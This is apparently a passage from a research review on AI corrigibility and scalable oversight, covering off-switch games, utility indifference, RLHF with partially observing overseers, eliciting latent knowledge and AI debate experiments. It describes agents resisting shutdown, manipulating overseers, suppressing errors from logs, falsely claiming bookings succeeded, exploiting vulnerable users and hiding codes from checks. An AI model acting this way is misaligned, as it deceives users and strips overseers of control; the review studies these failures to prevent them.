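In both this model and the off-switch game, the robot obeys because it is unsure what the human wants. Critics object that it becomes more certain as it learns, and so loses its reason to obey, a problem they call fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this objection as a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, to the Berkeley research group of Stuart Russell, who co-authored both models.

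Suppose an agent thinks one of three goals is the right one, and that each is equally likely to be it. Pursuing the right goal is worth 10, and pursuing either of the others is worth 0. People know which goal is right but are less capable, so if they shut the agent down and do the work themselves, the result is worth 6. If the agent had to act now, it would get 3.3 on average, so it would prefer to be shut down. But it could stay on, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for 10. It will resist shutdown unless watching lowers that value by more than 4.

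Defenders of the approach reply that this agent is right to keep running. If one of the three goals it considers is the right one, people also do better by leaving it on. But the right goal might be a fourth one that the agent has ruled out from the start. It will then settle on whichever of the three fits the evidence best, and no observation can lead it to the fourth. People could shut it down, add the fourth goal and restart it, but the agent would expect this repair to make things worse. So the dispute is largely about whether anyone can write down a range of possible goals that is sure to include the right one.

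*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the error is a single wrong sign. A safe action is always worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and the human knows which case she is in. One agent in ten has a programming error that makes it value the risky action at +54 when it is really worth −50. Such an agent then takes the risky action whatever she orders. This happens in 5% of all cases and lowers the average value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well she chooses her orders.

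A shutdown button doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. The faulty agent treats the overseer's order as evidence about which case it is in, but it expects the risky action to be better in both. If separate code shuts the agent down whenever the overseer orders a shutdown, she can order the safe action and shut down any agent that starts on the risky one. Sound agents then earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

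Even then, a faulty agent may find a way to reach its goal without entering any state where the button works. Carey therefore wants a shutdown module that is small enough for programmers to verify, attached to an agent that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey also doubts that an initial period of obedience is a sufficient check. An agent that cannot tell a good action from a bad one will record the human as ordering the same thing every time. It will conclude that it predicts her perfectly, and may take the bad action from then on.

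*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one over whether an agent ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. The answer depends on how reliable the agent is and how much it can lose. If overruling the human gains 1 point when the agent is right and loses 50 when it is wrong, the agent should overrule her only if it is right more than 98% of the time. The agent cannot use its own confidence to judge whether it is that reliable, because Carey's faulty agent is just as confident as a sound one.

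### Accepting correction without agreeing

Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that an agent should not need to agree with a correction to accept it. An agent with the wrong goals will judge the correction by those goals, so it will object exactly when its programmers most need to correct it. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, because a capable agent that had one might find a way to resist that its programmers had overlooked.

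Programmers can remove an agent's incentive to prevent a shutdown through a method called utility indifference. They adjust its payoff after a shutdown so that it always equals what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the shutdown button. But Soares and colleagues showed that the agent then acts as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If the agent can build a small arm that presses the button after tails, it values this plan at 10, because the coin must have landed heads if the button isn't pressed.

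A report could serve the same purpose as the arm. If only the agent can see the coin, it could report every tails to its overseer, so that she shuts it down, and not report heads. Its reports would look like admirable honesty about bad news, but the same agent would also prefer a 1% chance of 1,000 points to a sure gain of 20 if it could count on her to shut it down whenever the gamble failed.

Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to ensure that other systems it builds will shut down. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) later constructed a safety layer that removes an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals and gives it an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proof covers a large set of simulated worlds, but not those with hostile forces strong enough to break the layer.

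Nayebi instead ranks waiting for the human above all the agent's other goals. Suppose the task payoff lies between −10 and 10, and any irreversible action scores −1 on the goal of avoiding irreversible effects. The following weights would then satisfy the theorem's conditions.

| Goal | Weight | Most the agent could gain by not waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the human | 43 | Loses 86 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | 23 | 0 |
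| Telling the truth | 22 | 44 |
| Avoiding irreversible effects | 21 | 21 |
| Doing the task | 1 | 20 |

The agent's possible gains from not waiting add up to 85, less than the 86 it would lose, so it always waits. Switching itself off counts as not waiting, so even an agent that has found a serious fault must leave the decision to the human.

A trained agent would only approximate these scores. Nayebi proves that small errors lead to a small chance of failure. But to guarantee a failure rate below 1% with these weights and perfect planning, the learned total would have to be within about 0.001 of the true total in every possible situation, on a scale that reaches 75. Wider gaps between the weights would allow larger errors.

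Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can meet the formal conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. Whether its obedience helps depends on the human's orders, and so on what she knows when she gives them.

### What the human has to know

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a form of corrigibility that includes the human's side. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

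- Obedience: the agent would shut down completely if the human asked, whatever the circumstances.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she can expect to do better without the agent.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would not leave her below a neutral level of 0 on average.

Together, these guarantee that she gets at least 0 on average. Caution stops the agent from making itself indispensable, as it could by deleting the old login module before she has approved the new one.

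An agent can be obedient and still leave the executive without control. Suppose half of a coding agent's rewrites are harmful. With the values from the login example, +430 for a harmless rewrite and −840 for a harmful one, approving them is worth −205 on average. If the agent convinces her that only 30% are harmful, she expects +49 and approves. The agent would stop if she asked, but it has removed her reason to ask. Carey and Everitt give a similar example, in which an agent designed with utility indifference obeys every request but first manipulates the human so that she may fail to make one. The human's average payoff is −1/4, when shutting the agent down would have given her 0.

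An overseer with little information can still be vigilant if she is willing to stop the agent often. If the executive knew that half of the rewrites were harmful but not which ones, she would block them all and get 0. If the agent told her which ones were harmful, she would approve the rest and get 215 on average.

The definition protects her less when the average is positive. Suppose she knows that 30% of the rewrites are harmful, but the agent never tells her which ones. Given what she knows, approving is worth +49, so she counts as vigilant even though she never blocks anything. If the agent also meets the other two conditions, it is shutdown instructable. Yet she would get 301 on average if it told her about each fault. Carey and Everitt argue that an agent that ensures vigilance and is cautious cannot avoid shutdown by withholding information. This is true in the sense that the agent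 cannot push her *average* below zero, but she may still approve an individual harmful rewrite because the agent didn't tell her about the fault.

Carey and Everitt also propose a test of whether the human is really in control, based on what would happen if her preferences changed. A chatbot might manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then do the opposite of what she asks. It would shut down exactly when she wanted it to. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, she would get a utility of −1, which is worse than if the chatbot shut down. They prove that an agent passes this test for every change that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

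Designers cannot easily build these conditions into an agent, because vigilance and caution depend on the human's true values. If designers could write those values down, the human would have much less need to instruct the agent. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to describe the consequences of their plans and having AI advisers debate them.

### Three duties

These proposals combine three duties that an agent can keep or break separately. It must obey the overseer's orders, tell her what she needs to know before she gives them, and not choose what to tell her based on which order it wants.

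| | Obey | Inform before the order | Not select facts to steer the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | If the order fits her inferred preferences | No messages in the model | No messages in the model |
| Soares and colleagues | Yes | At least about broken safety measures | Yes, if this counts as manipulation |
| Nayebi | Yes | No | No, only false statements lose points |
| Carey and Everitt | Yes | Only as far as vigilance requires | Only as far as vigilance requires |

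An agent that stops when the executive tells it to, but never mentions the race condition, obeys her without informing her. Another agent might explain the fault but still carry out the rewrite after she has rejected it. An agent could also obey every order and say only true things, yet mislead her about which plans are safer by reporting faults only in the plans it dislikes.

The agent's duty to inform the executive is most urgent when she is about to shut it down, because afterwards it can't tell her anything. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls heavy machinery on a building site, where stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby. Likewise, the agent in the middle of converting customer records should mention the two formats before the executive decides, and then stop if she still tells it to.

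The duty not to steer is the hardest to define. An agent cannot report everything it has seen, so it should select the facts that matter to the overseer's decision. One possible test is whether it would report the same fact if it wanted the opposite decision. An agent that reports a fault only when it dislikes the plan fails this test, but one that reports every fault likely to cause failed logins passes, even though its reports affect the decision.

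A strict version of this duty would rule out some useful help, such as hiding the incompatible versions of CUDA. But an agent that can send text can label those versions instead. So an overseer who doesn't know whether her agent shares her goals loses little by insisting on the strict version, as long as she has time to read what the agent sends.

### What developers ask for

According to Fortune (2026), the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 requires them to be broadly safe before anything else, which means ensuring that humans can oversee AI during this stage of its development. Lawfare describes this as not undermining appropriate human mechanisms for oversight. A model may express strong disagreement through legitimate channels and may refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, but it may not resist correction by lying or sabotage.

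This is close to the position of Soares and colleagues. The model can accept a correction while saying that it disagrees. But the freedom to refuse makes its behaviour harder to interpret. Critics object that if a model has ethical goals of its own, its failure to cooperate is no longer a clear warning sign. An overseer who lacks the model's information may be unable to tell whether it refused because it had found a real problem or because its goals are wrong.

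Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, a model should fail a task rather than work around a rule. Suppose an agent knows that the test blocking a software release is faulty. It should leave the release blocked rather than disable the test. The delay is a real loss if the agent was right, but the overseer can see that the task has failed and ask why, whereas she may never notice a workaround.

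A rule against workarounds is easier to enforce than a duty to inform. A developer can sometimes see in the logs that an agent disabled a test. But she can penalise an agent for staying silent about a fault only if she knows that the fault existed and that the agent had noticed it.

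## What training rewards when the trainer sees less

A developer who hasn't noticed a fault may reward an agent for staying silent about it. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns to predict which output they prefer. Developers then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

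Earlier mathematical analyses of RLHF assumed that the people giving feedback see everything that happened. If they do, and their errors follow the Boltzmann pattern, the AI can infer from enough comparisons how much they value every possible course of events, up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so the AI can learn exactly what they want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) instead studies an overseer who sees only a log while the agent sees everything.

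### Two ways to look better than the best policy

The overseer reads the log, forms a belief about what the agent did, and gives feedback based on how good she expects that to be. Ordinary RLHF treats her feedback as a judgement of what actually happened, so training favours whatever looks best to her.

Let *G* be the true value of a course of events and *G*ₒ the value she expects after reading the log. Two quantities measure her error:

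- overestimation, *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*)
- underestimation, *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ)

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy π with a reference policy. The comparison uses the policy's average true value *J*(π), its average apparent value *J*ₒ(π), and the overseer's average overestimation and underestimation errors, *E*⁺(π) and *E*⁻(π).

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the overseer than the reference policy does (higher *J*ₒ(π)) and makes her overestimate more (higher *E*⁺(π)). The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

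In overjustification, the policy makes the overseer underestimate its performance less (*E*⁻(π) is lower) but performs worse (*J*(π) is lower). For example, a doctoral student who meets their adviser for an hour a week could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student instead spends the whole hour proving how much they did, the adviser is better informed about that work, but the two have no time left to plan.

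Their main theorem compares a truly best policy, π*, with a policy that looks best to the overseer, πₒ. It assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that π* is not among the best-looking policies, and that πₒ is not among the truly best ones. Under these assumptions, πₒ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

By definition, *J*ₒ = *J* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ for every policy. Since πₒ looks better than π* but is worse, *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must be larger for πₒ than for π*. So πₒ has either a higher *E*⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower *E*⁻, which is overjustification.

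### Hiding a failed installation

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, the software package from the earlier examples. A successful installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

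The log looks the same to her whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Let *h* be the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees this log. The table gives the true and apparent values of each policy in two cases.

| After the drivers, the agent | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, *h* = 50% | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, *h* = 90% |
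|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the agent should try it and log any errors. But an open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4 to the user, while she values an ambiguous short log at 1 − 6*h* on average, where *h* is the probability she assigns to the log hiding a failure. If *h* is 50%, the short log is worth −2, so the agent gets a better score by hiding the failure, which is deceptive inflation. Training favours the honest policy only when *h* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If she disliked hidden errors more, and valued a hidden failure 5 points below an open one, the threshold would fall to 50%.

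Once the agent has learned to hide errors, it never stops after installing the drivers, so she should be certain that the ambiguous log means failure. Lang and colleagues note that an overseer who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would value it correctly. In this example, she would value the hiding policy at 3 and the open one at 3.5. But the policy changes throughout training, and she has to judge each log without knowing which policy produced it.

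More suspicion can also do harm. When the installation has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers. But a user who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4, so the agent overjustifies by attempting the installation openly, which scores −2.5, to show her that it isn't hiding anything. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, *no* level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because a hidden attempt either visibly succeeds or produces the same log as stopping, and so always looks at least as good.

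A second example has the same problem with trust. An agent can install a package called NumPy quietly, logging only errors, or produce a long log that the user doesn't want to read. Quiet installation is best, and it has a 50% chance of success. If the user is 90% sure that an empty log means success, the trained agent skips the installation and she overestimates its work by 4.5 points. If she is only 10% sure, it installs the package with the long log. Training doesn't select the quiet installation at any level of trust.

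These examples are deliberately small, and the researchers chose the payoffs. When they trained agents on feedback from a simulated user, the agents changed their behaviour at exactly the predicted level of suspicion in the CUDA example and, with four exceptions, in the NumPy example. These results confirm the calculations but do not show how often real training rewards such behaviour.

### Correcting for what the overseer saw

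If the trainer knows what the overseer believes after reading each log, he can treat her feedback as a judgement of what she believes happened. Lang and colleagues show that this helps, but that some ambiguity may remain.

Her beliefs form a matrix **B**, with one row for each log and one column for each possible course of events. The operation **Γ** adds up the rewards along a course of events. Even with unlimited feedback, the trainer can infer *G* only up to a constant and an element of ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. This set contains the changes to *G* that could come from a change in rewards and that average to zero under her beliefs for every log she might see. Such a change would not affect her feedback. If the set contains only zero, her feedback is enough to determine what she wants.

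In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The trainer can therefore learn only the average value of the two cases from the user's feedback. Suppose the user thinks the cases are equally likely, and each is actually worth 10. Her feedback would fit equally well if a success were worth 20 with suppression and 0 without it. An agent trained on those values would suppress error messages, even if the trainer had modelled the user's beliefs perfectly. This ambiguity does not arise in the NumPy example.

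Lang and colleagues tested this correction on the two CUDA cases in the table and the two NumPy cases. Ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy in all four, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. It failed in the CUDA case where the chance of success was 50%, because of the remaining ambiguity. The other CUDA case was also ambiguous, and the researchers attribute the correction's success there to luck, so the theory accounts for only two of the three improvements. The program also specified the simulated user's beliefs, so nobody had to estimate them.

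When no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. If ambiguity remains, the correction can make behaviour worse. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

#### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe people's beliefs as a list of features, each present to some degree, because writing down a probability for every possible course of events is unrealistic. They recall a 2017 experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. The viewers' approval rewarded the wrong movement. A trainer who knew what the viewers believed could reward grasping instead.

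In this model, an overseer's feedback is the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she values it. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough across the things she sees. Suppose an executive cares about speed and failed logins, but none of the proposals she reviews makes her suspect a failed login. The developer can learn from her feedback how much weight she gives to speed, but not how much she gives to failed logins. If the developer also shows her some incident reports in which the login failures are obvious, the developer can learn the second weight from her reactions.

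The trainer then has to apply that weight to rewrites whose faults she missed, so she needs to know which rewrites have faults. Lang and Forré assume this knowledge in the basic model, then relax the need for an exact model of her beliefs. A trainer can use a different set of features, as long as the resulting model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain features that translate into hers. The proposal is theoretical and depends on extracting what the AI knows.

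### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers had already been working on how to train an AI to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using many devices that people don't know how to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. People rate these forecasts, and the AI carries out the plan whose forecast they would rate highest.

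Suppose an AI plans how to protect a diamond, and an overseer rates each plan by the camera video it produces. A plan that stops the thief gets the same rating as one that lets the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, because both produce the same video. More cameras would help, but the AI might find plans that fool all of them. Still, a model that predicts the video correctly must represent the tampering somewhere. This problem is related to informed oversight, but the aim here is to get the information out of the model itself.

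Christiano and colleagues first consider adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, a direct translator, puts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. The other, a human simulator, gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

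| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief visibly took it | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and faked the video undetectably | Stolen | Safe |

Only the last case distinguishes the direct translator from the human simulator, and people cannot label it correctly. If they include it in the training data by mistake, they will label it "safe", and training will favour the human simulator. Even with perfect labels on the simple cases, nothing in the data favours the direct translator. Relying on a human simulator would also restore the original incentive to tamper with the camera, because its answers would add nothing to what people already believed.

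#### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which did this work, offered prizes for better training methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. The judges looked for counterexamples, meaning possible situations where a method would still produce a dishonest reporter.

Some proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer for two identical videos even when the diamond is safe in one situation and gone in the other. But a dishonest reporter can also earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

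Random stories might be less useful than true ones, so other proposals rewarded the reporter for helping a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could then hide a code in its wording. Restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers makes this harder, but the reporter could still hide a code in its answers about things the video doesn't show, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Those answers would be consistent and useful to the second AI, but not necessarily true.

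Another idea was to penalise sudden changes in the answers. In one example, a thief raises a screen showing a fake video, taking half as long on each attempt as on the one before. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames, so nobody can see it move. The direct translator would answer almost identically for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to measure how much the situation has changed. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes what that state represents. An honest reporter would then also have to change its answers abruptly.

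A trainer could also limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter reads. This might favor honest answers, because the reporter needs to know what is in the video to simulate a person but might need only a few facts about the diamond to answer honestly. In some situations, though, working out what a person will believe takes fewer facts than working out what is true. Compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it has a similar weakness, because the shortest summary that answers people's questions might describe what they would believe.

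These counterexamples show that the proposals don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that trained reporters would usually be dishonest. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case, so they count any consistent counterexample against a method, however unlikely. The Alignment Research Center expected that, in practice, the best form of compression would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. An overseer would still need to know which answers came from translation and which from imitation.

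### Training models to convince hurried evaluators

Two experiments from 2024 tested what models learn from imperfect feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues), people judged a model's work from before and after RLHF, with too little time to check it fully.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. In the other task, the model wrote short programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The researchers used two easy tests because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

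The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions for each task without knowing whether each came from the model before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
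|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved their work more often. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The last column compares only items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

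Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few careless evaluators were responsible for the increase in errors. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individuals, depending on the setting. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Models trained to maximise actual correctness misled people much less often when their answers were wrong, so the flawed reward seems to have contributed to the problem.

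The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so they were harder to check by reading. On the questions, the model's invented evidence became more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers more consistent.

#### The 2026 challenge

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was correct. The model in training saw only a short part of the passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. When they repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of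 the time.

With the full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. This makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF would have had the original effect. But Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, it learned little, but reward still didn't increase at the expense of correctness. The missing text therefore explains why accuracy didn't improve, but this run contradicts their claim that it fully explains why the original model gained reward while becoming less accurate.

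Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, was published with a reply in which the original researchers defended the setup. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also pointed out that many developers shorten their training texts to save computing power.

The first defence is reasonable for the reward model, which stands in for a badly informed overseer. But the model in training usually hadn't seen the relevant text either, so it had no private information to conceal. It learned to argue persuasively for a guess. That is a problem, but a different one from an agent knowing more than its overseer.

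The programming results are better evidence, and they suggest that a model can learn to pass people's simple checks without solving the problem. They are also flawed, because the training setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics write in the LessWrong version of their critique that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

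### Training on users who cannot see a failed booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users who gave ratings like a thumbs up or down. In one setting, a user asks an assistant to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The assistant calls a booking tool and gets an error that the user cannot see. This closely resembles the hidden CUDA failure, except that here the assistant itself tells the user the outcome.

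The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round they collected conversations and trained the model towards those with the best ratings and away from those with the worst. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the user should make the trip, or carried on as if it had not tried to book anything.

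Two features of the design made lying more attractive. The ratings covered only a short conversation, so the assistant's ratings didn't suffer if a user later arrived at a hotel without a reservation. The tool's error message also included an instruction not to suggest making a booking after an error, which ruled out one honest way to be helpful. The users were language models, so the result shows what this kind of feedback can teach a model but not how often real users give it.

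The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. The assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training now favoured a behaviour that the filter was worse at recognising.

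In a different setting, users asked for advice about problems such as addiction. When only 2% of them were vulnerable users, who were likely to reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their profiles and give them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the trained model and the original. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but could improve the test scores.

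Chandna and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on this experiment, accept that training on user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they doubt that this conclusion extends to paid evaluators. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge it, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that evaluators share, for example if none of them can see the failed booking.

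## Experiments with judges who cannot see the evidence

In the booking experiment, the assistant was the user's only source of information, and it got better ratings when it lied. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that an overseer could use a second AI that is rewarded for exposing the first one's lies. In their method, called debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is right. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

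Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge learns nothing from the recommendation alone.

### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

To create an information gap, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had debaters answer questions about science fiction stories that the judge could not read. The stories were about 6,300 tokens long, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. The judge saw only the question, the arguments and whatever the debaters quoted from the story. General knowledge was little help because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of debates the judge initially put the probability of each answer within five percentage points of 50%.

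Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of exact quotation. The software highlighted these quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate. Her score was log₂(*p*), where *p* was the probability she gave to the right answer, and she lost 0.05 for each extra round.

The judges were always people. In some sessions the debaters and consultants were people too, mostly students from a university debate team, and in others they were copies of GPT-4.

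| Who argued | Judge's accuracy, debate | Judge's accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Judges in the human debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average, yet their accuracy was within nine percentage points of the 92.5% ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong.

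Accuracy understates how badly consultancy went. Judges of human consultants scored −1.24 on average, but they could have scored −1 by giving each answer 50% and stopping immediately. Confident mistakes lost them many points, and long sessions lowered their scores further.

GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. AI debate may therefore have shown no benefit in 2023 because the debaters were weak.

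### Why verified quotations matter

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with stronger AI debaters, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the most persuasive. A tool marked each quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
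|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

As the AIs became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates, where persuasive skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one. Judges became less accurate in consultancies, where persuasive skill helped a dishonest consultant more than an honest one.

Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could say. AI judges were most accurate when the debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Without quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer can invent a version of the story in which that answer is right, and the judge cannot check it.

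A verified quotation is like the signed test log, evidence that an agent can withhold but not forge. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage that counts against it, but in a debate the opponent can quote that passage. Debate also helps with claims that no quotation could prove, such as "nothing in the story contradicts this". If an opponent who has read the whole story and wants to win cannot produce a contradiction, there probably isn't one. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters (402 characters compared with 362), and suggested that debaters need fewer quotations because an unrefuted claim is already credible.

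Verifying a quotation shows only that the words are in the text. When human judges chose the wrong answer, the most common cause was that the honest debater had made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

A judge may reach the right verdict and still be misled about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study a debater that can win with many different sets of accurate claims and can choose among them to influence the judge's other beliefs. They show that a bias too small to change the verdict can still convey a good deal of information over many rounds. For example, an agent defending a software release to an executive could use true quotations that all happen to make one supplier look careless. The executive would be right to approve the release,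 but the agent would also have influenced her next decision about that supplier.

### When the judge already has the facts

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, three of which hid an article from the judge. On those three, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering alone. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave judges little or no advantage, and the strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, did worse with it. Debate beat consultancy on all kinds of task.

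Judges who could read the hidden article did better still. An overseer who can get the evidence and has time to read it should therefore do so rather than rely on a debate about it.

Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that argued for the answer they would have chosen themselves, which was right 88% of the time on the hidden-article tasks. Judges believed these consultants about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Overall, judges were more accurate with these consultants than in debates where one side chose its answer in the same way. Judges were much more accurate in the debates only when the chosen answer was wrong.

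Much of debate's usual lead over consultancy therefore comes from making the consultant lie half of the time. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when her consultant is right and 5% of the time when the consultant is wrong, and that adding an opponent changes her accuracy to 85% and 50%. The opponent then raises her overall accuracy only if the consultant is right less than about 82% of the time. Even if the consultant is right more often than that, an opponent can still be worth adding if wrongly approving something does much more damage than wrongly rejecting it.

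#### People with mistaken beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tested 507 people and did not use a hidden text. Participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the claims, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

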